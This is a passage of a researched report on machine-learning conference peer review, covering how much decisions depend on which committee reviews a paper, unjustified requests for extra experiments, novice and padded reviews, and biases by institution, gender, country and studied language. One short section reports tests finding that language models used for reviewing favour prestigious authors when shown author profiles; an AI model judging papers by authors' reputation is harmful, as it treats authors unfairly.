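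But the ban also covers requests for small experiments. Under CoRL's rule, the reviewer in the optimiser example could not ask for a better-tuned baseline, and would have to either trust the baseline or reject the paper over a doubt the authors could have settled overnight. A rule like CVPR's, which limits only large requests, handles this case better, though it leaves more to the reviewer's judgement.

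### TMLR's two questions

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) addresses the problem through its acceptance criteria. Its reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. A paper does not have to be important or beat the state of the art.

Under this standard, the optimiser paper has a good chance if it limits its claim to models of about 150 million parameters and its baseline is well tuned, because people who train small models would want to know about it. The broader version would fail the first question, but changing a sentence could fix that.

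TMLR judges importance separately from acceptance, by awarding certifications to some papers, including those that would probably earn a talk at a top conference. Extra experiments can matter for these awards. For example, the certification for reproducing earlier work requires authors to add significant value through further baselines, analysis, ablations or insights. A group that cannot afford this extra work may miss the certification, but its paper can still be published.

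The conferences could easily adopt the first question, and most already include some form of it. Adopting the second would be a bigger change, because a conference that accepts about a quarter of its submissions has to choose among sound papers, and reviewers looking for a reason to prefer one may well settle on the size of its experiments. TMLR's standard also leaves readers to find the important papers among the sound ones.

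### Do reviewers follow the instructions?

Some reviewers clearly do not follow the instructions. Purkayastha and colleagues found that unjustified requests for experiments were the most common form of lazy thinking in the passages they examined from 2022 ARR reviews. At ACL 2023, where reviewers had the earlier list of shortcuts, authors still flagged 5.4% of reviews for lazy thinking. A year later, an area chair complained in a blog post about reviewers who asked for experiments "just because". None of this shows how often reviewers would have made such requests without the instructions.

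Reviewers may break the rules partly because the rules are hard to apply. Even the experts who classified passages for Purkayastha and colleagues often disagreed, so a volunteer checking a draft just before the deadline will probably miss some breaches.

Reviewers confirm on the NeurIPS form that they have read the guidelines for the paper's contribution type, but this is weak evidence that they did. They can select the right type in a second without reading the guidelines, because the authors have already named it.

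Researchers could use ARR's changes to measure the effect of an instruction. The duty to justify extra experiments was not in the 2023 list, and authors have been able to report common problems with reviews since October 2024. ARR collects reviews for research from people who consent, so a researcher could take random samples from before and after each change and remove the dates. Experts could then judge whether each request for an experiment came with a reason and, if they also had the papers, whether the reason was good. If unjustified requests fell only after authors could report them, that would suggest the threat of a report mattered more than the instruction.

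## How much does a decision depend on who reviews the paper?

In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave some papers to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed much more often on which papers to reject. Newer estimates from ICLR suggest that a paper's first scores now predict less accurately how other reviewers would judge it, partly because more papers fall close to the acceptance threshold.

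### The NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs of NIPS (now NeurIPS) in 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and put each one through the whole review process twice. They split the reviewers into two committees at random but assigned the area chairs by hand so that both committees had enough expertise. Each paper's authors wrote a separate rebuttal for each committee, and a paper got in if either committee accepted it. All but four of the papers completed the process.

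By 2021, submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers believed that reviewing had become more arbitrary. To find out, that year's program chairs repeated the 2014 experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. Each paper got two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, whom the organisers split at random between two copies. Neither committee knew that a second copy existed. In 2014, the area chairs had known which papers were duplicates, though the reviewers had not.

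| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Average acceptance rate of the two committees | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Share of split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| The same share if both had chosen at random | 73.8% | 77.3% |

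The 580 papers that neither committee accepted in 2021 include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) calculates that the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers when those 118 are excluded.

Rejections were more consistent than acceptances. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it 17.5% of the time in 2014 and 14.9% of the time in 2021.

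### How a quarter becomes a half

Disagreement on a quarter of the papers sounds modest, but these committees accepted only about a quarter of the papers in the first place. Suppose two committees judge the same N papers, each accepts a share *a* of them, and they disagree on a share *d*. Each committee then accepts *a*N papers. Because both accept equally many, the *d*N split papers divide evenly, with *d*N/2 accepted only by the first committee and *d*N/2 only by the second. The share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejects is therefore

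(*d*N/2) / (*a*N) = *d* / (2*a*)

In 2014, *d* was 0.259 and *a* was 0.262, which gives 49%. If both committees had picked papers at random, each would have rejected 74% (1 − *a*) of the other's choices.

If the committees accept different numbers of papers, each rejects a different share of the other's choices, and the formula gives an average of the two shares. The difference was small in 2021, when one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195. The second rejected 51.9% of the first committee's choices, and the first rejected 49.2% of the second's.

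In 2014, the two committees rejected about 49% of each other's choices, but higher figures also circulate. Price (2014), in *The NIPS Experiment*, a blog post from the week the results came out, calculated about 57%, compared with 77.5% for random decisions. Price assumed that each committee had accepted 22.5% of its papers, in line with the conference's overall target. Langford's blog post, also called *The NIPS experiment*, used 22% and arrived at about 60%. Both rates were too low for the duplicated papers. The counts that Cortes and Lawrence later published show that the committees accepted 43 and 44 of them, not the 37 or 38 that Price had inferred, and agreed on 22 acceptances, where Price's numbers imply about 16.

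The 2014 sample was small, so the choice between 49% and 57% matters less than it seems. Each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept anywhere from 38% to 64% of them again. The 2021 result is more precise. Huang estimates from the same data that the other committee would reject between about 45% and 57% of accepted papers. If the share rejected was still 50.6% in 2025, a different committee would have rejected about 2,700 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted that year.

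Accepting fewer papers would make the conference's choices more arbitrary. In 2021, area chairs marked decisions that could easily have gone the other way. If NeurIPS had rejected the marked acceptances, it would have accepted only 16.0% of papers, and each committee would have rejected 63.2% of the other's choices. If it had accepted the marked rejections instead, it would have accepted 34.4% of papers, and each committee would have rejected 42.7% of the other's choices. The committees agreed least about the papers they rated highest. One picked 29 for talks or special recognition and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

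### Borderline papers and real disagreements

Many of the split decisions concerned borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed, and got answers about 99 of the 203. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. The area chairs' earlier marks suggest that borderline papers played a smaller role. Counting near misses as agreement lowers the share of split decisions by about three-tenths, from 23.0% to 16.0%.

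Other disagreements were real. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Sometimes the committees valued the same contribution differently. Sometimes one found a faulty proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed, and in those cases the decision depended on whether the paper happened to reach a reviewer who knew the relevant literature. Beygelzimer and colleagues do not report how often the committees differed over whether a paper needed another experiment.

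Discussion with authors barely increased agreement between the committees. The correlation between their average scores for a paper was 0.575 before the discussion and 0.586 after it.

One flaw in the experiment may have inflated the disagreement. For 50 papers, authors replied only to the reviewers of the copy with the better scores. An undefended copy is easier to reject, so the two decisions are more likely to differ if the other copy is accepted. This may also explain why the duplicated papers had a lower acceptance rate than the rest (22.7% against 25.8%).

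The organisers saw no sign that decisions had become less consistent since 2014, which they took as fairly good news about the conference's growth. They advised authors not to be too discouraged by a rejection and future chairs to be cautious about making NeurIPS more selective. Some disagreement seems unavoidable. In a survey of the 2021 authors, even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

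### Agreement is not correctness

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers according to the number of references, but they would choose badly. The same would be true if both rejected every paper with small experiments. Cortes and Lawrence also see some value in inconsistent mistakes, because consistent ones could exclude the same kind of paper every time. If reviewers differ, a small group whose work most of them undervalue may eventually find a sympathetic committee.

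Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 reviewers' scores with how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at picking out good ones.

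That conclusion is reasonable for 2014, but the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and such a narrow range makes any link between scores and citations harder to detect. The 584 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could not trace probably had few citations, and including them might have shown that low scores predict low impact better than the correlation of 0.22 suggests. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a paper is correct. Reviewers' confidence in their reviews predicted citations better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25 among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts readers.

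They also modelled each score as the sum of three parts: a quality that all the paper's reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed the effect of harshness or leniency, shared quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the remaining variation. When they used this model to simulate a conference with three reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted a little over 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. Differences of opinion can therefore explain much of the inconsistency, even if no reviewer is careless.

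### Has it become worse since 2021?

According to Huang, the two NeurIPS experiments are still the only direct measurements at a machine learning conference, because reviewing hundreds of papers twice takes a lot of work. Two studies from 2026 instead use ICLR's public scores to estimate what a second committee would have decided. They appear to disagree about the trend, but they use scores from different stages of the process.

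Huang used the final scores of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 to simulate two committees reviewing each paper. The method estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the papers and how much from the reviewers, and infers from past decisions which scores lead to acceptance. With each year's actual number of reviewers, the committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of the papers, with no reliable trend over the nine years. The method probably overstates how consistent committees are. For 2021, with four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, while NeurIPS had measured 26.6% among papers that reached a decision. Adding some randomness to the area chairs' decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%.

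Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that acceptance has become a steadily less informative signal about a paper. Using the ratings reviewers gave before the discussion, they simulated a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average rating, then repeated the simulation with new reviewers. In the table, "top-tenth papers" are those that would rank in the top tenth if a great many independent reviewers read them.

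| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Acceptances that fresh reviewers would repeat | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 56% | 13% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 54% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 52% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 47% | 25% |

Choosing papers at random would repeat 32% of the acceptances. Because NeurIPS accepts a smaller share of papers, we compare the conferences by how many fewer acceptances are reversed than under random choice. At NeurIPS 2021, each committee rejected 35% fewer of the papers the other had accepted than it would have by choosing at random. The reduction is similar in the simulated first round of ICLR 2023, at 36%, but only 22% in that of ICLR 2027.

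Careless reviewers do not seem to be the cause. From 2023 to 2025, reviewers of the same paper differed in their ratings no more than before, but the papers became harder to tell apart. The share of ratings that were an 8 out of 10, a clear acceptance, fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, and by 2025 six ratings in ten were a 5 or a 6, just below or just above the threshold. Arbuzov and colleagues cannot say whether a smaller share of papers was outstanding or reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, also found no consistent fall in the typical quality of reviews at major AI conferences, using automated measures they had checked against human ratings.

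Most of the sharp drop in 2027 came from changes to the procedure. ICLR replaced its six-level rating scale with a four-level one, and papers had about three reviews each, down from about four. This left so few possible average ratings that 21% of the simulated papers tied at the acceptance threshold. The simulation picks among tied papers at random, whereas a real area chair reads the reviews, so the actual effect may be smaller. The 2027 ratings also date from early November 2026, when the discussion had barely begun.

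Final scores may hide the decline because discussion makes the scores of a paper's reviewers more similar. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after rebuttal and discussion. At NeurIPS 2021, however, discussion hardly brought separate committees closer to each other. Arbuzov and colleagues imitated the changes in scores in a simulation that gave reviewers no new information, and the simulated reviewers agreed more but selected worse papers. Real rebuttals can correct misunderstandings, but the scores alone don't show how often that happens. To settle the question, ICLR would have to run an experiment in which two committees review the same papers.

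More reviewing would help only a little. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that restoring the 2026 number of reviews per paper would take 33,000 more reviews in 2027, or about fifty years of full-time work. In the simulation, these extra reviews would raise the share of accepted papers that truly rank in the top 32% from 58.5% to 60.8%.

### Are inexperienced reviewers worse?

The shortage of experienced reviewers matters if a decision depends so much on who reviews the paper. But a trial at ICML 2020 suggests that very junior researchers can review well if somebody selects and guides them.

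For *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues recruited master's students, junior doctoral students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading American universities. In a practice round, 134 of them each reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers. The organisers invited the 52 who wrote the best reviews to review for ICML. Only about one in eight of these would have met the conference's usual requirements for volunteers. Each reviewed three papers, always as an additional fourth reviewer, and could ask a senior researcher for help with questions.

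Area chairs, who did not know which reviewers belonged to the trial, rated the novices' reviews at 2.26 on average and other reviews at 2.08, on a scale from 1 to 3. Stelmakh (2020), in *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer-review process*, reports that 30% of the novices' reviews exceeded the area chairs' expectations, compared with 14% of the others. The novices were no harsher than other reviewers, and they revised their reviews after reading the rebuttal in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for the others.

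The organisers of the trial kept only the best of the 134 students, gave them about half the usual number of papers and matched the papers more closely to their interests, so the result does not show that an average student reviews as well as an average professor. Among ordinary ICML reviewers, the volunteers, who were mostly early in their careers, received slightly lower ratings than reviewers the program chairs had invited. First-time reviewers may also try harder. At NeurIPS 2020, area chairs rated them slightly higher than people who had reviewed for a major conference before.

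Length may also have inflated the ratings of the novices' reviews. These were about two-thirds longer than the others, and longer reviews get better ratings even when the extra words are worthless. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this at NeurIPS 2022 in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. They padded ten real reviews by repeating the summary, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then showed 458 experienced reviewers and area chairs either an original or a padded version, chosen at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, the originals averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29.

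The gain from padding and the novices' advantage at ICML both equal about 9% of the range of their rating scales. Length could explain a good part of the novices' advantage, but probably not all of it, because their reviews had less extra length than the padded ones, and the two scales and groups of raters differ.

The padding had its largest effect on ratings of how completely the review covered the paper. Listing every experiment that comes to mind also makes a review longer and apparently more complete. The result suggests that an area chair could mistake such a list for diligence, although Goldberg and colleagues did not test lists of requests.

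They also found that people who judge reviews disagree about as much as people who judge papers. When two evaluators each compared the same two reviews, they disagreed on which was better about 30% of the time. Authors were the least reliable judges, rating reviews that recommended rejection 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended acceptance, even when the reviews were similar in length and outsiders thought them about equally good. The ratings had no consequences and all the evaluators had volunteered, so people might judge differently if reviewers could be penalized for low ratings.

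### What an unlucky decision costs a small group

No study has measured whether inconsistent reviewing harms groups with little compute more than others. There are good reasons to expect it does, but they are inferences.

Chance affects a group more when it submits fewer papers. If each paper has an independent 25% chance of acceptance, a group that submits two papers a year has a 56% chance of getting none accepted, compared with 0.3% for a group that submits twenty. Cortes and Lawrence make a related point about young researchers, whose short publication lists depend heavily on a few uncertain decisions.

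Resubmission also exposes a paper to more reviewers, each of whom may ask for something new. In the simulation of ICLR 2027, a paper at the threshold has about a 40% chance of acceptance. If its authors resubmit it until it is accepted, with the same odds each time, they need 2.5 submissions on average. Suppose each submission gets three reviews and 3% of reviews contain a costly request, the lower estimate from the 2021 survey. The chance of receiving at least one costly request is then 9% for a single submission and 19% by the time the paper is accepted. If 6% of reviews contain one, the chances are 17% and 34%.

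This calculation assumes that reviews are independent. In practice, several reviewers may ask for the same experiment, and authors who have already run it won't face that request next time. But an experiment they still have to run is a far greater burden for a group with four GPUs than for one with 400.

Inconsistency can also spare authors an expensive experiment, because the next committee may not ask for it. The closest evidence is about ethical objections. At NeurIPS 2021, the two committees flagged 23 and 22 of the duplicated papers for an ethics review, but only three papers were on both lists. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), which followed such objections across repeated submissions to ICLR, argues that reviewers lose their influence once they reject a paper and that the next reviewers may never raise the same concern. Requests for experiments are much more common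 than ethics flags and may recur more often. If they recur as rarely as ethics flags, authors who cannot afford an experiment may do better to submit the unchanged paper elsewhere than to work for months on the experiment.

Resubmitting a rejected paper in the hope of more favorable reviewers has drawbacks. For example, Stelmakh reports from another ICML 2020 trial that reviewers gave lower scores when they learned of the earlier rejection. Authors with enough compute to run a requested experiment during the rebuttal can instead try to persuade the current reviewers. Arbuzov and colleagues looked at ICLR papers on which one reviewer's rating was well below all the others. ICLR accepted 53% of these papers when that reviewer raised the rating and 19% when the reviewer did not. The raised rating did not necessarily cause the acceptance, since better papers may also have had better rebuttals.

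Some authors give up after low scores or a rejection. At ICLR 2025, authors withdrew a quarter of the reviewed papers, most of which had low first scores. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that about 9% of these withdrawn papers (about 256) would have ranked in the top quarter after many independent reviews, assuming that authors decided whether to withdraw based only on their average score. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that 71.2% of 24,900 submissions rejected by ICLR never reappeared on a preprint server or in an indexed publication. Such a search can miss papers that return under a new title, and many of the missing papers may not have deserved publication. Neither study recorded the authors' resources, so nobody knows how many of these papers disappeared because a small group lacked the resources for another round.

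## Which authors and which kinds of paper do reviewers treat worse?

Unlike bad luck with reviewers, a bias harms the same people every time they submit. Reviewers who can see authors' names favour famous authors and well-known institutions. The large machine learning conferences hide the names, and the remaining advantage is small. It appears mostly among papers also posted as preprints, which are public and carry the authors' names. The best evidence of bias against a kind of work is for papers about languages other than English. The evidence of bias against simple methods and negative results is mainly complaints from authors and experiments from other fields.

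### When reviewers can see the names

WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, used to show reviewers the authors' names. In 2017 its organisers tested the effect of hiding them, as Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) report in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*. They split 242 reviewers at random into two equal groups and showed only one group the names and affiliations. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

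Tomkins and colleagues used the ratings from reviewers who could not see the names as a measure of a paper's quality, to separate it from the effect of a name. They calculated how much a famous name multiplied the odds that a reviewer who could see it would recommend acceptance. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a paper with a 30% chance of a positive recommendation has odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying these by 2.10 gives 0.90, which is a 47% chance.

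| Feature of the paper | Papers | Odds multiplied by | A 30% chance becomes | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 47% | Yes |
| A famous author | 81 | 1.63 | 41% | Yes |
| An author at a top-50 university | 135 | 1.58 | 40% | Yes |
| Same country as the reviewer | 146 | 1.15 | 33% | No |
| A female author | 219 | 0.78 | 25% | No |

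The average score was about the same in both groups of reviewers, so seeing names changed which papers reviewers preferred without making them more generous overall. Reviewers who saw the names also bid for fewer papers, 19.9 on average compared with 24.9 for the others, and their bids leaned slightly towards papers from top universities and companies.

The weak point of the WSDM experiment is its measure of quality. The ratings of two reviewers who could not see the names had a correlation of only 0.38. If papers from top companies really were better, two such ratings would capture only part of the difference, and the rest would look like bias. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier work had found this method unable to limit false alarms reliably. The experiment also stopped before the reviewers' discussion, so it doesn't show how many decisions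 the names would have changed. On the other hand, even the reviewers who could see the names on the website read papers without them, which may have weakened the effect.

Tomkins and colleagues also describe two trials from other fields. In one, an orthopaedics journal sent reviewers an invented study that listed two past presidents of a surgeons' academy as its authors. Of the 119 people who completed a review, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable. They had all read the same paper, so its quality could not explain the difference. In the other trial, which covered 1,498 papers at an economics journal, showing reviewers the names did not significantly help authors at top institutions, but it did help those at middle-ranked ones. Names can sway reviewers, but the size of the effect varies between settings. WSDM later switched to double-blind review.

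### Rejections, citations and first speakers

Reviewers who don't know the authors' names can still see information that might sway them, such as a paper's earlier rejections, which some conferences have asked authors to declare in the hope of saving reviewers work. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested how knowing about an earlier rejection affects reviewers' scores. The reviewers were the students who wrote practice reviews for the ICML 2020 trial of novice reviewers, and they did not know they were taking part in a second experiment.

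Each student reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers. For 65 of them, a short checklist on the first page stated that NeurIPS had rejected the paper the year before. Another 68 saw the checklist without that line. On a scale from 1 to 10, the students told of a rejection gave scores 0.78 points lower on average (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). On separate five-point scales, they marked the papers down most for quality (0.46 points) and least for originality (0.21 points, not statistically significant).

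Both groups reviewed the same papers, and the extra line was shown to reviewers at random, so differences between papers cannot explain the result. However, the result applies only to novices, and experienced reviewers may react less. The students also had no discussion that might have changed their minds.

Reviewers can learn of an ICLR rejection even if the authors don't declare it, because the reviews are public. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* reports that researchers are concerned about resubmission bias. Stelmakh suggests that conferences should reveal a paper's history only after reviewers submit their first reviews.

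Resubmitted papers are not necessarily weak. Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *An Open Review of OpenReview*, found that papers posted online more than three months before ICLR's deadline scored higher and were accepted more often than newer ones. They suspect that other conferences had rejected many of these papers. That would be consistent with the experiment, since the authors may have improved their papers and the reviewers may not have known about the rejections.

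Reviewers may also score a paper differently if it cites them. In *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, Stelmakh and colleagues examined initial scores at ICML 2020 and at EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation. They compared the scores that cited and uncited reviewers gave the same paper, so the paper's quality could not explain any difference. They also adjusted for the reviewers' expertise, seniority and interest in the paper.

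| Conference and method | Papers | Higher score from a cited reviewer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC 2021, linear model | 283 | 0.23 on a 5-point scale | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| ICML 2020, linear model | 1,031 | 0.16 on a 6-point scale | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| ICML 2020, matched reviewers | 60 | 0.42 on a 6-point scale | 0.10 to 0.73 |

A reviewer might also have a good reason to mark down a paper that leaves out the reviewer's own relevant work. At EC, reviewers reported missing references in 110 reviews, but in only three cases the complaint concerned the reviewer's own work and justified a lower score. Stelmakh and colleagues removed those papers from their analysis. They could not rule out that cited reviewers like a paper's general approach more than their stated interest suggests.

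The effect on any one paper is small. One extra point from one reviewer moves a paper up by about 11% in a ranking by score, so 0.23 points would move it by roughly 2% or 3%. Newcomers and people who work outside the reviewers' own lines of research are the most likely to lose out, though the study did not test this.

By contrast, it made no clear difference who spoke first when reviewers discussed a paper. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, using 1,544 papers at ICML 2020 that looked borderline and had divided their reviewers. For 755 papers, chosen at random, the organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later the most negative one to join in. For the other 789, they reversed the order.

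If the first speaker had great influence, papers for which a positive reviewer was asked to open the discussion should have done better. ICML accepted 21% of them and 25% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The confidence interval runs from a loss of eight percentage points to a gain of one. Not everyone did as asked, and the requests changed who opened the discussion for only about 44% of papers. The effect of a positive first speaker could therefore be about twice as large as these figures, but the largest plausible gain would still be only about two points.

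### Preprints and well-known universities

Reviewers may come across a preprint by accident or go looking for it. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at ICML 2021 and EC 2021, and more than a third said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing. The true share may be higher, since reviewers have reason not to admit searching. The survey does not show whether the searches changed any scores. Preprints from higher-ranked institutions were only slightly more visible outside the review process. The correlation between rank and visibility was 0.06 at ICML and 0.05 at EC.

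Tran and colleagues used ICLR's public records to study 5,569 papers from 2017 to 2020. They found no meaningful relationship between a university's rank and its papers' scores. But among papers with the same average score, area chairs were more likely to accept those from the ten highest-ranked universities. The advantage was equivalent to adding as much as 0.15 points to a paper's average score.

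Most of the advantage of top-ten universities came from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell. When their papers were online as preprints during reviewing, these three universities had an advantage of 0.67 points. For universities outside the top ten, a preprint made no significant difference. Tran and colleagues singled out the three universities because they showed the clearest advantages, which makes a chance finding more likely. Once they also adjusted for the reputation of each paper's last author, the advantage of a top-ten university was no longer significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.072), although they describe it as significant.

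Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, used a much larger sample and planned more of their tests in advance. They selected the 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 whose scores were closest to the acceptance threshold, where area chairs have the most freedom. Among papers with similar scores, they compared those that had an author from one of the top 25 computer science institutions with those that did not. They had institutional data only from 2021 onwards.

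ICLR accepted papers without such an author 0.5 percentage points less often in one part of the data and 1.6 points less often in the other. Neither gap was distinguishable from chance in a stricter test, which shuffled the institutional labels at random to see how often similar gaps appeared. Among 5,486 borderline papers from ICLR 2026, the gap was 2.8 points and was distinguishable from chance in the same test (p = 0.033). Ibrahim and colleagues registered their plan before they collected the 2026 data, so this is their best evidence that the gap is real.

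In the earlier years, the gap was 3.4 points among papers that had a preprint before the decision and 0.2 points among papers that did not. Area chairs who recognise authors and trust well-known institutions more would produce this pattern. However, authors choose whether to post a preprint, and those who do may differ from the rest in confidence, seniority or subject. The study also doesn't show that any area chair saw the preprints.

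A gap between papers with equal scores may reflect real differences in quality rather than unfairness, because area chairs also read the reviews and rebuttals. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore checked how the papers fared later. If area chairs had demanded more of lesser-known institutions, both the accepted and the rejected papers from those institutions should have turned out better than others with the same scores. Instead, papers from institutions outside the top 25 received fewer citations, whether ICLR had accepted or rejected them.

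This makes a large, unjustified penalty less likely but doesn't rule one out. Well-known institutions attract citations partly because of their reputation, and adjusting for the authors' earlier citations may not remove all of that advantage. Area chairs could also be using names as a fairly accurate guide to quality. If papers from top institutions are slightly better on average than their scores suggest, an area chair who favours them for that reason will make choices that look justified by later citations, while judging individual authors by where they work. Double-blind review exists to prevent such judgments, even when institution is an accurate guide to quality.

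The two ICLR studies reached different conclusions about who benefits. Tran and colleagues found an advantage for the top ten universities, but Ibrahim and colleagues found almost no gap between the top ten and the rest. In their data, institutions ranked 11th to 25th had a larger advantage than the top ten did. The effect evidently depends a good deal on which institutions count as prestigious. Even a gap of 3.4 points is modest compared with the effect of chance, since two committees at NeurIPS disagreed on about a quarter of all papers.

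However, *The present and future of peer review* points out that small disadvantages can add up. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,149 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Those from outside the top 25 ended up in less prestigious venues than the extent of their revisions would predict. The researchers attribute this to differences in authors' ability to absorb a rejection and try again at a good venue. Access to compute may be part of that ability, but the study did not measure it.

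### Gender and country

Evidence of bias against women is inconsistent. The WSDM trial found no significant effect, but Tomkins and colleagues combined it with six earlier studies, mostly from other fields, and concluded that women's papers fared worse overall when reviewers knew who wrote them. Some of those studies compared a venue before and after it began hiding authors' names, so their results may partly reflect the growing number of women in research.

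Tran and colleagues found that women received lower scores at ICLR and had a lower acceptance rate. Differences in topic between men's and women's papers did not fully explain the lower acceptance rate. The study used the genders of first and last authors in 2020, taken from personal web pages where possible and otherwise guessed from names. Adjusting for topic does not adjust for the papers' quality or the authors' experience and resources, so the gap could have arisen before review. Ibrahim and colleagues compared papers with equal scores and found a small advantage for teams with a woman in one part of their data and a small disadvantage in the other. They also inferred gender from names, which is less accurate for some countries than for others.

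The authors' country made little difference at the decision stage. Between 2019 and 2025, ICLR accepted papers from outside the rich Western democracies slightly more often than other papers with the same scores. In 2026 it accepted them 1.5 percentage points less often, but that gap could be due to chance. Authors from outside those democracies do seem to fare worse when they have posted a preprint. Between 2019 and 2025, ICLR accepted their papers 2.6 points less often if they had posted one and 1.8 points more often if they had not.

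These comparisons would miss a bias that had already lowered the scores. Lepp and Smith (2025), as summarised in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026), found that ICLR reviewers criticised writing more severely when the authors worked in countries where English is less widely spoken. Some of those papers may have been harder to read.

Experiments in other fields can hold the text constant. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes one in which 899 American public health professors each rated four research abstracts. Changing the authors' affiliation from a poor country to a rich one made the professors more likely to recommend one of the abstracts to a colleague, but the results for the other three were inconclusive. The change did not affect how strong the professors thought the evidence was.

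### Reviews written with language models

Language models can show similar biases if they see who wrote a paper. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) tested them with invented author profiles and concluded that current models were susceptible to several biases. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of AI reviewing, raises the same concern in its title.

At a double-blind conference, the model should receive a paper without names. A bias towards prestigious authors can then affect the review only if the reviewer adds the names, the model finds the preprint online or it has memorized the paper from its training data. Tests with invented profiles cannot show how often this happens. Models have also changed a great deal since 2025, so any bias in current reviews may differ in size from the bias in those tests.

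### Which kinds of work fare worse?

Reviewers can undervalue certain kinds of research even when they treat all authors fairly. Barkhordar and colleagues studied how NLP reviewers respond to the language a paper is about. They defined a remark as biased if it judged the paper by its choice of language without regard to what the authors claimed. For example, one reviewer wanted a paper that was explicitly about Korean to include tests on Japanese. The same request would be fair if the authors had claimed that their method worked across languages.

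NLP researchers with access to the full papers labelled 529 passages from reviews. Barkhordar and colleagues then used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to search 15,645 reviews for such remarks.

| Language of the study | Reviews | Reviews with a biased remark | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12,125 | 45 | 0.4% |
| One other language | 676 | 100 | 14.8% |
| Several named languages | 1,913 | 80 | 4.2% |
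| Chinese only | 352 | 37 | 10.5% |

Of the 676 reviews of papers about a single language other than English, 71 contained an unfairly negative remark about the language and 31 contained unearned praise, such as the view that more work on neglected languages is always good. At that rate, a paper with three independent reviews has about a 28% chance of getting at least one such negative remark.

Among the negative remarks in this group, 65% demanded evidence that the method worked in other languages, although the authors had not claimed it did. The most common form of this bias is therefore a request for an extra experiment. For the group with the hospital letters, finding and labelling a dataset in another language could take much longer than running the methods on it. Another 19% of the remarks played down the importance of the work, for example because few people would use it, and about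 10% treated English as the standard that the results had to meet.

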